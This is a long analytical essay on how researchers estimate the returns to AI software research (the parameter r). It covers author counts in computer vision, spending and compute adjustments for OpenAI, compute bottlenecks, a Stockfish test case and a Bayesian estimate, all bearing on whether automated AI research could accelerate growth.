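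One could also argue for a much narrower count than Erdil and colleagues used. Most research on deep learning for vision is about tasks other than ImageNet classification, such as reading medical scans, tracking people in video or generating pictures. Peking University alone published about 1,100 English-language articles on computer vision between 2019 and 2024, according to ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks research. Erdil and Besiroglu's sample of ImageNet classifiers contains only 124 models from the whole decade. Their sample isn't a full list, but the contrast suggests that few authors in the field work on ImageNet.

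That minority's share of all authors affects r only if it changed over time. Researchers have probably moved towards applications as the basic methods have matured, which would have reduced the share. If the share working on classifier efficiency fell from 30% to 10% over the decade, the number of these authors grew at 0.53 a year, and r would be 1.75. There seem to be no data on the share, and some of the people who left may have kept contributing indirectly, since a technique invented for video can end up in an image classifier.

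Economists who compare research effort with progress have long struggled to measure research input. Bloom and colleagues considered studying the falling price of light, which has good historical data, but gave up because the progress came from electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they didn't know how to count all the relevant research. Critics of the cases they did publish argued that other reasonable measures of input would change the results, especially for computer chips. Erdil and colleagues think their weak result for the US economy strengthens that criticism.

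### A fashionable label and a changing workforce

The term "deep learning" became popular during the same decade. The AlexNet paper's title contains "deep convolutional neural networks" but not "deep learning". If a paper's wording influences its labels, the count probably misses some early work on neural networks and includes later papers whose authors applied a standard network to a new problem and put "deep learning" in the title. Both errors make the count grow faster than research effort, so both make r too low.

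One way to check would be to trace how the label spread. The *keyword cascade plots* from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) chart deep-learning papers in different research clusters each year from 2010, along with the citations between clusters. A similar chart for vision could show how much of the growth occurred in clusters that work on network design and how much in clusters that mainly use the results, but it couldn't show how many hours people worked.

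The average author's research effort may have changed too. In a field that doubles every 13 months, almost half of the authors joined within the past year or so. This needn't distort the estimate of r, because the share of newcomers stays the same under steady growth. But if the boom drew in more occasional contributors, such as doctors who joined a single project on scans, effort per author fell and the estimate is too low. If better software and tutorials let each person try more ideas, effective effort per author rose and the estimate is too high.

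Newcomers may also be less talented than those already in the field. Erdil and colleagues cite work by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu on why the marginal researcher can be less productive than the average one. If so, counting researchers overstates the growth of effective research, and r per unit of effective research is higher than 1.45. This decline in quality is part of the effect of doubling the number of human researchers, so an estimate of that effect doesn't need to correct for it. A correction is needed when estimating the effect of doubling a workforce of identical AI systems, because copies of the same system don't get worse as their number grows.

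Publication delays bias the estimate of r only if they affect one series, the author count or efficiency, more than the other. A paper from 2016 may describe work from 2015, but a constant delay shifts the whole series without changing its growth rate, provided that growth is steady. A shrinking delay does change the growth rate, and the delay may have shrunk when researchers began posting papers online before peer review. If it fell from twelve months to six over the decade, the author count would grow about 5% faster than actual effort, and correcting for this alone would raise r from 1.45 to 1.52. But the dates of new classifiers also come from publications, so efficiency would appear to grow 5% faster too, and the ratio of the two growth rates would stay the same. An error would remain if, for example, the database was still missing some of the latest papers when Erdil and colleagues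 ran their search. In that case, the author count grew too slowly and r is too high.

### Work from other fields

Computer vision also benefits from research that neither label covers, so an author count for the field leaves that work out. Better methods for training networks help with every kind of data, and the transformer came to vision from research on language. Vision research has also contributed to language models. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which are shortcuts between the layers of a network.

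The effect on r depends on how fast outside research grew. Suppose the growth rate of total research input is a weighted average of the growth rates of vision research (two thirds) and outside research (one third). If outside research grew at 0.2 a year, total input grew at 0.49 and r is 1.88. If it grew at 0.9 a year, total input grew at 0.72 and r is 1.27. Few research fields grow as fast as deep learning for vision did, which suggests that omitting outside research usually makes r too low. The main exception is the computation available for experiments, which is also missing from the author count and grew very quickly.

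Ho and Whitfill expect an error in the same direction when analysts measure input for language models only at AI companies. Academic research probably grew more slowly than the companies did, so including it would lower the measured growth of input and raise r. But they add that ideas from outside the companies may be much less useful, because nobody knows whether they will work in very large training runs. This objection is weaker for vision, where many university groups can afford to run the standard test.

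Outside work also makes r ambiguous, because it could mean the return to all relevant research or to vision research alone. In the first case above, doubling all relevant research would yield 1.88 doublings of efficiency. Doubling only the vision researchers would yield two thirds of that, or 1.25 doublings, because the outside work stays the same. Dividing by the growth of vision authors gives 1.45, which is too low for all relevant research and too high for vision research alone. Forecasts of automated AI research usually concern effort across all of AI, so the figure for all relevant research is the right one to use.

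### Yearly and cumulative input

The ratio estimate compares efficiency with the number of researchers active in a given year. But efficiency at any time depends on all the research done up to then, which is why the solution of the Jones law contains the integral of I^λ. When λ is 1, this integral is the total number of researcher-years. If R is that total, including the earlier research that produced the starting level of efficiency, then A is proportional to R^(1/β), and r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

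The distinction between yearly and total input makes no difference if growth has been steady and exponential since far in the past. If yearly input I grows at rate g, the total of all past input is I/g, which also grows at rate g. With a doubling time of 13 months, the total in 2012 would equal about 1.6 years of research at that year's pace, and this ratio would stay the same in later years.

When growth is uneven, yearly and cumulative input give different estimates of the returns to research. The table compares three hypothetical paths, each with a 590-fold rise in the yearly number of authors between 2012 and 2022. The calculations use a λ of 1, an average efficiency doubling time of nine months, and a growth rate before 2012 equal to that of each path's first five years.

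| Growth rate of yearly input, first five years | Growth rate, last five years | Increase in cumulative input | r from yearly input | r from cumulative input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.27 | 1,740-fold | 1.45 | 1.24 |
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 590-fold | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 0.27 | 1.00 | 160-fold | 1.45 | 1.81 |

New fields often grow fastest at the beginning, as in the first row. If deep learning for vision did, the yearly count makes r too high. This error would partly offset the one from defining the field narrowly, which probably makes r too low.

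The result also depends on how much relevant research took place before 2012. If earlier work on vision and neural networks amounted to ten years of research at the 2012 pace, instead of 1.6, and yearly input then grew steadily at 0.64, cumulative input would have risen only 93-fold over the decade, and r would be 2.0. Ignoring all earlier research and counting from 2012 would be the opposite error. The total would start at zero and rise very steeply at first, and the estimate of r for 2013 to 2022 would be 1.28.

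Erdil and colleagues derive conditions under which dividing growth rates approximates r even when growth isn't steady. If yearly input keeps rising and λ is large enough, the latest years dominate the sum, and the ratio is close to the true r whatever path input took. With a small λ, earlier years count for more and the ratio can be inaccurate. They also warn against extending the sum into the distant past, because few fields have followed the same law that long. The sum should start early enough that the initial level of efficiency hardly matters, but how early depends on the unknown value of β.

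Even "number of unique authors" is ambiguous. A yearly count counts someone five times if they published in five different years, while a running count of everyone who has ever published counts them once. The two grow at the same rate if the field grows steadily and people stay in it for a constant length of time. If people started staying longer, the yearly count would grow faster than the running one.

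### The choice of 2012

Both efficiency trends begin with AlexNet, so research input is also measured from 2012. That is an unfortunate starting year for input, because the field was small and its vocabulary unsettled, which makes its authors hard to count. Erdil and colleagues define the average growth rate of input as the logarithm of the ratio of the final count to the first, divided by the number of years between them. This formula ignores the counts in between, so the result depends heavily on how many authors the database finds in 2012. If the true number of authors that year was twice the count, input grew at 0.57 a year and r is 1.63; if it was half the count, input grew at 0.71 a year and r is 1.31.

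A later start could give a very different estimate of r. On the first path in the table, input grew at 1.00 a year until 2017 and at 0.27 afterwards. If efficiency doubled every nine months throughout, the ratio estimate from yearly input would be 0.92 for the first five years and 3.4 for the last five. The early period alone would suggest that r is below the threshold for accelerating growth, while the later period alone would suggest that it is far above. A single average over the decade would hide this difference, which is a sign that the field was not growing steadily enough for the ratio to work.

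## Measuring research input by spending and compute

Spending can measure research input more fully than an author count, because salaries rise with experience and research budgets cover computers as well as people. But the best-known spending figure for computer vision starts from a count of authors and leaves out computers.

### Davidson's estimate of 1.25

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) forecasts how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of mental work to being able to automate all of it. The forecast needs a figure for the returns to spending on AI software research. Davidson puts recent growth in real spending at about 20% a year and guesses that it will rise to 25% once governments and companies realise how much advanced AI is worth. Davidson then multiplies the 25% by an r of 1.25 to conclude that training efficiency would grow at 31% a year, so the ratio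 of the two growth rates is not evidence about r.

The 1.25 comes from computer vision. For efficiency, Davidson used Hernandez and Brown's sixteen-month doubling time, which is a growth rate of 52% a year. For input, Davidson used a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, who counted the researchers publishing papers in three areas of machine learning and multiplied the number in each country by the average salary of scientists there. Adjusted for inflation, this measure grew between 2012 and 2020 by 20% a year in vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in graphs. The ratio of efficiency growth to input growth in vision is 52/20, or 2.6, which Davidson rounded to 2.5 and then halved to get 1.25.

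The vision data gave Davidson an r of 2.6. Davidson halved this as a judgement, following Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra reasoned that researchers working on ImageNet get quick feedback, and would be slower to reduce the computation needed for something nobody has built before. Davidson adds that people may tend to measure progress in areas where it is fast, but also notes that some improvements save more computation in large training runs than in small ones, which would justify a smaller reduction in r. An r of 2.5 would bring the forecast date for AI that can do virtually all mental work forward by about three years. Davidson's simulations allow values of r from 0.8 to 5.

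Halving only the numerator is also a little odd, because if the aim is a figure for AI as a whole, the growth of input should describe AI as a whole too. Vision progress after halving is 26% a year. Dividing that by the 36% growth of input in language processing gives 0.72, and dividing it by the 42% for graphs gives 0.62. Davidson concedes that starting from the 42% would probably have led to a lower r, although efficiency in that area may have grown faster.

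The input figure is also uncertain. It grew at 0.20 a year, while the count that Erdil and colleagues used grew at about 0.64, a threefold difference between two measures based on vision authors over much the same years. Salary weights would slow the growth if most new authors worked in countries with low pay, and Besiroglu may have defined the field more broadly. Davidson suspects that even 20% is too high. The weights are meant to reflect the quality of researchers, but national averages don't account for the fact that newcomers in any country are mostly young. Davidson's model also requires the growth of cumulative input, which was probably slower than 20% if the field grew more slowly before 2012. Both corrections would lower input growth and so raise r.

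For computer chips, Davidson had data on actual research budgets. Cumulative real spending on semiconductor research grew at 5.4% a year between 2006 and 2022, and the computation that a dollar buys on graphics chips grew at 28% a year, which gives an r of 5.2 for hardware.

### Correcting for wages and chip prices

The 28% growth in computation per dollar makes AI research budgets hard to interpret. A laboratory that spends the same amount on graphics chips every year gets about a third more computation each year. If its salary budget also stays the same while wages rise, it gets less labor. Research input includes both labor and computation, so measuring its growth from spending requires adjusting for changes in wages and the price of computation.

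Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for this. Spending is the sum of price times quantity over all inputs, and its growth therefore splits into a price part and a quantity part. Write S_i for the share of research spending that goes to input i. Then

g_I = Σ S_i g_i = g_spending − Σ S_i g_price,i

The research inputs are researchers, experimental compute (computation used to try out ideas) and the computation that runs AI systems when they help with research. Growth in research input is the average growth of these inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. This equals growth in total spending minus the average growth of input prices, weighted the same way.

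A hypothetical laboratory spends 40% of its research budget on staff and 60% on compute. Its spending grows at 0.80 a year, wages grow at 0.05, and the price of computation falls at 0.28. Input prices therefore change by 0.4 × 0.05 − 0.6 × 0.28, or −0.15 a year, and research input grows at 0.80 + 0.15, or 0.95. If efficiency grows at 1.1 a year, r is 1.1/0.95, or 1.16. An analyst who adjusted all spending for wage growth alone would estimate input growth at 0.75 and r at 1.47.

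Using spending shares as weights assumes that laboratories try to keep costs down. If an extra dollar of compute produced more progress than an extra dollar of salary, such a laboratory would move money from salaries to compute until an extra dollar of either produced the same progress. At that point, if the laboratory spends 60% of its budget on compute, 1% more compute produces as much progress as any other 0.6% increase in the budget. Real laboratories can't hire or buy chips instantly, and may misjudge what they need. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the shares then reflect what a firm believes about its inputs, which is still informative.

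The data for this calculation hardly exist. No existing price index fits AI research, and nobody publishes how much of a laboratory's research budget is spent on running AI assistants. Cunningham and colleagues did not need the spending shares when they estimated an r of 1 for language models, because they assumed that researchers and experimental compute both triple every year, which means the weights make no difference. They left out AI assistants, which were probably little used in 2024, when the study's efficiency figure was estimated. Leaving them out would matter now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Even at 2% of research spending, an input growing that fast adds about 0.18 a year to g_I.

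### The estimate for OpenAI

With only researchers (L) and experimental compute (K), a common way to combine them is the Cobb-Douglas form, I = K^(ε_K) L^(1−ε_K). The exponent ε_K is the percentage by which research input rises when compute rises by 1%. Taking growth rates gives

g_I = ε_K g_K + (1 − ε_K) g_L

This is the spending-share formula again, with ε_K as the share that goes to compute and the assumption that the share stays constant.

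Ho and Whitfill, whose paper counts gave an r above 1 for vision, also applied this formula to OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025. They put the growth of compute at 1.3 a year, from the company's annual spending on it, and the growth of staff at 0.85. For ε_K they used OpenAI's 2024 budget, with $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes the compute share 59%. Counting only research staff, and including their shares in the company and a broader set of research costs, raised it to about 75%. They settled on the midpoint, 0.67. Efficiency grew at 1.1 a year, or threefold, according to estimates for language models in general. So

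g_I = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15, and r = 1.1/1.15 = 0.96

Here r is the return to doubling researchers and compute together. Automated research on a fixed stock of computers would increase only the labour. If AI systems do all the research, labour is proportional to efficiency, A, and research input is proportional to A^(1−ε_K), where ε_K is the weight on compute. Each doubling of efficiency then less than doubles research input, and growth accelerates only if (1 − ε_K)r is greater than 1. For OpenAI that product is 0.33 × 0.96, or about 0.32. With two thirds of the weight on compute, r would have to be above 3 for growth to accelerate.

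Other values are plausible for several of these inputs. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, cite OpenAI staff growth of 1.6-fold a year, a rate of 0.47 instead of 0.85. If the 1.3 for compute measures spending that wasn't adjusted for falling prices, computation grew faster, at perhaps 1.58 assuming chips improve at 28% a year. Cunningham and colleagues also list an efficiency estimate of tenfold a year, which covers all improvements in training, not just those in the initial phase.

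| Change to the OpenAI calculation | g_I | r | (1 − ε_K)r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Compute share 0.59 | 1.12 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Compute share 0.75 | 1.19 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Staff growth 0.47 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 0.35 |
| Compute growth 1.58 | 1.34 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Efficiency growth 2.30 (tenfold a year) | 1.15 | 2.00 | 0.66 |

Using a different headcount series is enough to move r across 1, so the estimate of 0.96 is weak evidence about which side of the threshold OpenAI was on. The estimate for labour alone is more robust and stays below 1 in every row. It would exceed 1 only if efficiency grew about 33-fold a year, which is extreme but within the range of 16 to 60 that MIRI found for recent language models.

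Whitfill and colleagues treat experimental compute as the only research input in their main model, which amounts to setting ε_K to 1. OpenAI's r would then be 1.1/1.3, or 0.85, and automated researchers would add nothing if the stock of computers were fixed. They chose this partly for simplicity, and say that it rules out an explosion driven by software alone. In an appendix that includes labour, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of AI's time horizon (the length of the tasks it can complete) by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model. The appendix cites Ho and Whitfill but puts the weight of 0.67 on labour, whereas Ho and Whitfill put it on compute. Correcting this would make the slowdown about 48%.

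### What compute would do to the vision estimate

The vision estimate of 1.45 attributes all the progress to authors, but they also had more and better computers every year. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) studied two computer vision tasks and found that producing new ideas in them depends notably more on capital than traditional research does. In deep learning, capital mostly means computers, so ε_K for vision is probably substantial.

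No measured series seems to exist for vision researchers' experimental compute, so every compute growth rate in the next table is hypothetical. The calculation keeps Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month doubling time (0.92 a year) and the implied growth in authors (0.64). It tries two values of ε_K, OpenAI's 0.67 and a lower value of 0.33, which might suit a field where many university groups work with modest equipment.

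| Hypothetical story about compute | g_K | r if ε_K = 0.67 | Labour alone | r if ε_K = 0.33 | Labour alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget stays flat, chips improve | 0.28 | 2.32 | 0.77 | 1.78 | 1.19 |
| Computation per author stays the same | 0.64 | 1.45 | 0.48 | 1.45 | 0.97 |
| Budget per author stays flat, chips improve | 0.92 | 1.12 | 0.37 | 1.27 | 0.85 |
| Compute grows like the training runs of notable AI models | 1.50 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

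"Labour alone" is (1 − ε_K)r, the number of times efficiency doubles when researchers double and compute stays the same.

If computation per author never changed, r stays at 1.45 but measures the return to doubling authors and computers together. Doubling the authors without giving them more computers would yield between 0.48 and 0.97 doublings. The third row assumes that each author's budget for computers stays level while chips get cheaper. This seems cautious for the decade after AlexNet, when graphics chips became standard equipment, yet it lowers r to between 1.12 and 1.27. The last row uses the growth of training compute for notable AI models, four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which is probably too fast for vision research as a whole. The return to labour alone exceeds 1 in only one of the eight cases, which implausibly assumes that the field's total budget for computers stayed level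 while the number of authors grew almost 590-fold.

### Can labour replace compute?

These corrections depend on the Cobb-Douglas form, which assumes that researchers can substitute moderately well for computers. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs raises its compute per researcher by σ%. Cobb-Douglas is the case σ = 1. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a fixed stock of computers. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of computers caps research input however much labour is added.

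Epoch AI has argued for a low ceiling by analogy with factories. In American manufacturing, the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7, and at that value, they wrote, an explosion driven by software would fizzle out before efficiency had risen tenfold. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, works out what such a figure implies. Economists usually write the combined input as

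I = (εK^ρ + (1 − ε)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If ρ is below zero and compute K stays fixed at 1, even unlimited labour can't raise I above ε^(1/ρ). An elasticity of substitution σ of 0.7 implies a ρ of about −0.4. If labour and compute now matter equally (ε = 0.5), the ceiling is then about six times today's pace. With ρ at −0.2, it is 32 times today's pace.

Davidson finds a ceiling of six implausible. Unlimited brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early, run smaller ones and tune every part of the software, and most of these options have no close counterpart in a washing-machine factory. The factory estimates also come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automated research could raise labour by many orders of magnitude. They also don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster. Davidson concludes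 that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case a shortage of compute would make little difference until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. This conclusion rests largely on intuition about how fast research could go, which is close to the question being asked. Davidson also describes the essay as thrown together quickly.

The ceiling is also sensitive to the starting weights. With ρ = −0.4, it falls from six to 2.7 if compute's share is 0.67, as at OpenAI, and rises to 16 if the share is 0.33. One reader of Davidson's essay objected that the same formula would have given the same low ceiling to a world with a single slow researcher, or to one whose only computer was a person with an abacus. Both worlds could have improved by far more than a factor of six.

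Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research directly. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to chip rental prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour, and the laboratories responded by using much more of it per employee. The response was large enough that they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

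They then changed the unit from raw computation to near-frontier experiments, meaning test runs about as large as the laboratory's biggest models. As those models grew, each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computation became cheaper. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as expected if they couldn't do without the experiments. With this unit, the estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour is useless without more experiments.

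The data can't show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. Controlling for training compute in the second version therefore removes all the variation in research compute, so the estimate of σ reflects only how headcount moved with prices. The one-third figure may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

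Davidson's more basic reply to the argument from fixed computers is that researchers need experiments, and better algorithms let each experiment use less compute. When efficiency doubles, the same machines can run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Because both inputs double together, total research input doubles too, however well one can substitute for the other, and the threshold for r returns to 1.

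But if experiments that need less compute count as more research input in the future, they must also count that way in the past, which lowers the estimate of r. For OpenAI, the number of experiments at a fixed capability grew at 1.3 + 1.1, or 2.4 a year. In the Cobb-Douglas case, total input then grew at 0.67 × 2.4 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.89, and r is 0.58 instead of 0.96. The threshold also drops, from 3 to 1, and r is still below it. The two conditions are algebraically equivalent, so r always falls on the same side of the threshold in either set of units.

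The reply is stronger if labour and compute are complements, because it then removes the ceiling altogether. Whether growth accelerates would depend on whether r, with experiments as an input, is above 1. This is uncertain for OpenAI, because input grew at between 0.85 (labour) and 2.4 (experiments), so r could be anything from 0.46 to 1.29. The reply also assumes that the same discoveries reduce the compute needed for experiments and for automated researchers at the same rate. The rates may differ, because experiments consist mostly of training models and automated research mostly of running them.

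A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments are informative. Better algorithms don't increase their number, because laboratories use the compute they save to train more capable models, and the experiments must then use similarly capable models. Davidson responds that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller runs, and that the field's history is evidence against the sceptic. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen sharply over ten years. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

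That is a good argument if progress held steady, but the evidence that it did is weak. In vision, Erdil and Besiroglu simply assumed it. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the most valuable improvements in language models help mainly in large runs, which gives the sceptic some support because small experiments could easily have missed them.

Laboratories could settle much of this themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would expect with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

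## When the ratio misleads, and the Bayesian estimate for vision

The ratio estimate is reliable only if analysts measure research input well and efficiency has settled into steady growth. In a field still approaching its steady growth rate, the ratio is wrong even if they count every author and computer correctly.

### A ratio of 1.3 when r is 1

The exact solution of the Jones law shows how large the error can be. Choose units in which efficiency and research input both start at 1, so that θ is the growth rate of efficiency at the start. If input then grows at a constant rate g_I, the solution is

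A^β = 1 + (βθ/(λg_I))(e^(λg_I t) − 1)

Suppose a field has λ and β both equal to 0.4, so that r is exactly 1. Suppose also that input grows at 0.637 a year, the rate implied for vision authors, and that efficiency A initially grows at 1.5 a year, doubling every five and a half months. After ten years e^(λg_I t) is 12.8, so A^β is 28.7 and A is about 4,400. Efficiency has therefore grown at an average of 0.84 a year, and the ratio estimate of r is 0.84/0.637, or 1.3. An analyst would conclude that automated research could accelerate, although the true r is exactly at the threshold for acceleration.

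The error comes from the early years. Efficiency growth falls from 1.5 a year to 0.76 after five years and 0.67 after ten, approaching 0.637. The ratio is 1.5 over the first five years and 1.1 over the last five. A slow start has the opposite effect. If efficiency had initially grown at 0.3 a year, the ten-year ratio would be 0.74.

Small exponents make this worse because efficiency takes longer to settle. With the same fast start and a true r of 1, the ten-year ratio is 1.8 if λ and β are both 0.1, but only 1.07 if they are both 2. A fast start is plausible for vision because AlexNet opened a new approach in 2012, and the easiest improvements to it had not yet been made.

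### The chess engine

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, is the best real test of the ratio estimate, because its developers measure the effect of each improvement. They express playing strength in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. Erdil and colleagues converted these points into efficiency using the project's figures on how much a program gains from extra computing time. About 99 points correspond to a doubling of efficiency. This gave them 255 dated efficiency values. For research input, they used the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where the project tests proposed changes.

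Efficiency grew at 55% a year and the number of tests at 23%, so the ratio estimate is 2.4. (If these are ordinary annual percentages, the ratio of continuous rates is 2.1.) Erdil and colleagues then fitted the Jones law to the detailed series by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. Their version of the law allowed for sudden jumps because efficiency jumped in 2020, when developers added a small neural network. They estimated λ at 0.39, β at 0.48 and r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which makes the ratio estimate almost three times too high.

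The fitted values show why. With tests growing at 0.23 a year and an r of 0.83, efficiency should eventually grow at only 0.19 a year. But growth approaches that rate slowly, and even near the end, the remaining gap takes almost eight years to halve. In a smooth version of the fitted law, average efficiency growth of 0.55 a year over ten years means that growth started at about 1.6 a year and was still 0.3 a year a decade later.

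The 0.83 is also uncertain. Its standard error is large enough that r could be slightly above 1, though not close to 2.4. The data suggest that testing mattered, since a statistical test rejects λ = 0 (p = 0.004). When Erdil and colleagues fitted the law to the first 80% of the record, the version with λ free to vary made the rest about 16 times more probable than the version with λ fixed at zero. But they chose the split so that the 2020 jump fell in the first part, and they consider the evidence weaker than they would like.

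Epoch AI gives the Stockfish estimate more weight than the vision estimate because the chess data are better, and counts it as weak evidence against accelerating growth. The Stockfish estimate also has the advantage of measuring the compute needed to run a program rather than to train one, as the argument for the threshold of 1 requires. However, it measures research input in tests rather than people, and a single chess engine may be a poor guide to a whole research field.

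Dividing the vision estimate by three would also be a mistake. If the author count is right, input grew nearly three times as fast in vision as in chess, so efficiency would have settled much faster. With the same λ of 0.39, the gap would close at a rate of 0.25 a year in vision, compared with 0.09 in chess. The ratio could still be wrong for vision, but probably by less than for chess.

### One growth rate and three unknowns

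The ratio of growth rates can be calculated for any two rising series, whether or not one affects the other. If research effort had no effect (λ = 0) and efficiency grew at a constant rate, dividing that rate by the growth rate of the number of authors would still give 1.45, as would dividing it by the growth rate of anything else that doubled every thirteen months.

The Jones law has three unknowns: λ, β and θ. Two dated values of efficiency, and the record of input between them, give one equation. Estimating all three unknowns therefore requires at least four dated values, or at least five to allow for random variation. For vision, Erdil and colleagues had a single average growth rate, which gives one equation.

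Many different histories satisfy it. In each row of the following table, efficiency doubles every nine months on average over ten years while input grows steadily at 0.637 a year:

| λ | β | r | Efficiency doubling time at the start | Efficiency doubling time after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.7 months | 19 months |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 3.9 months | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 27 months | 6.7 months |
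| 0.58 | 0.4 | 1.45 | 9 months | 9 months |
| 0 | 0 | Research has no effect | 9 months | 9 months |

The first row looks far-fetched, since nobody has suggested that vision efficiency was doubling every seven weeks in 2012. A dated record of efficiency could rule out the first three rows, or confirm one of them. But even a perfect record could not distinguish the last two, because efficiency and input follow the same paths in both.

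The retrained classifiers behind the sixteen-month figure suggest that efficiency growth slowed. The efficiency of Hernandez and Brown's record-holders rose 4.3-fold between 2012 and 2014, doubling every 11 months, and about another tenfold by 2019, doubling every 18 months. If the number of authors grew steadily, this slowdown would mean that efficiency growth started out above its settled rate and that the ratio estimate is too high. However, six models dated only by year are weak evidence, and growth in the number of authors may have slowed as well.

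More dates help less when efficiency and input rise together. As a rule of thumb, Erdil and colleagues multiply the number of observations by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the two series, to get the effective number for estimating λ and β separately. For US productivity and research effort ρ is 0.974, so 67 years of data are equivalent to about three observations. The six record-holders in vision supply five intervals, which would be equivalent to half an observation at a correlation of 0.95.

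The ratio r = λ/β is much less affected by this problem, provided that research has some effect. In their fit to the US data, Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and β at 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. Among resampled datasets in which λ was positive, however, r had a standard error of only 0.06. λ was negative in 6 of 100 resampled datasets, and including these makes the standard error of r effectively infinite.

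### A Bayesian update on one data point

Maximum likelihood can't produce an answer from one growth rate, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference for vision. This method starts with a probability distribution over the unknowns, called the prior, and gives more weight to values that make the data more probable. The resulting distribution is called the posterior.

To say how probable the data are, the law needs a random element. Erdil and colleagues used

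dA/A = θA^(−β)I^λ dt + σA^(−β/2)I^(λ/2) dW

The first term on the right is the Jones law. In the second term, dW is a continuous stream of random shocks and σ sets their size. The quantity A^(−β)I^λ sets the pace of research. When it doubles, twice as much research happens in a year, so expected progress doubles, but the random part grows only by a factor of √2 because independent shocks partly cancel.

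Most equations of this kind have no exact solution, but this one becomes manageable if we track A^β instead of A. Roodman (2020), who used a similar process to model the growth of the world economy since 10,000 BCE, gives a formula for the probability of moving from one value to another. For vision, the data point is a nine-month doubling time sustained for ten years, which multiplies efficiency by about 10,300. We can use the formula to calculate the probability of that increase, given the observed growth in authors and any values of the four unknowns.

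For λ and β, Erdil and colleagues chose half-Cauchy priors, which allow only positive values and have a very long upper tail. Each has a median of 1, with 90% of the probability between 0.08 and 12.7. Since r is the ratio of the two, its prior is even wider. The update changed the three distributions as follows:

| | Prior median (90% interval) | Posterior median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 1 (0.08 to 12.7) | 1.41 (0.29 to 6.02) |
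| β | 1 (0.08 to 12.7) | 0.99 (0.22 to 4.05) |
| r | 1 (0.027 to 37.5) | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |

Half of the posterior for r lies between 1.24 and 1.60. The probability that r is above 1 is between 75% and 95%, so the result favours acceleration but does not establish it.

The separate exponents remain very uncertain, with upper limits about 20 times their lower limits. The median for λ, 1.41, is also hard to believe. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.7 times as fast, as if researchers helped each other more than they got in each other's way. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers. Ho and Whitfill, who applied the same Bayesian method to paper counts, call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They hope that r can still be estimated reasonably well even though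 λ and β can't. This is reasonable if growth was close to steady, but the method largely assumes that it was.

### What narrowed the interval

The update reduced the ratio of the upper to the lower limit of the interval for r from 1,400 to 3. Much of this narrowing comes from the prior for θ, and one average growth rate seems too little information to produce it.

A prior for θ needs a time scale, because typical progress per month is very different from typical progress per decade. Erdil and colleagues set the scale so that efficiency typically grows at rg_I initially, the rate at which the ratio estimate is exactly right. They chose this because efficiency and research input grow exponentially together in many fields, but they warn that the choice is quite significant when there is only one data point.

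If efficiency growth starts at rg_I and input grows steadily, efficiency keeps growing at that rate, apart from random shocks, and a nine-month doubling time implies an r of 1.45. The prior already favoured the ratio estimate, so the posterior median of 1.44 does not independently confirm it.

For r to be far from 1.45, efficiency growth must have started far from rg_I, or the random shocks must have been large. In the earlier table, the row with r = 1 requires a starting growth rate 3.3 times the typical one. A half-Cauchy prior puts the probability of a multiple at least that large at about 18%. The row with r = 0.5 requires a multiple of 15, and the probability of one at least that large is about 4%. With larger exponents, the starting rate hardly matters after ten years, so r must be close to 1.45 unless the shocks were large.

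The other software fields that Erdil and colleagues studied show how much the width of the interval depends on the growth of input:

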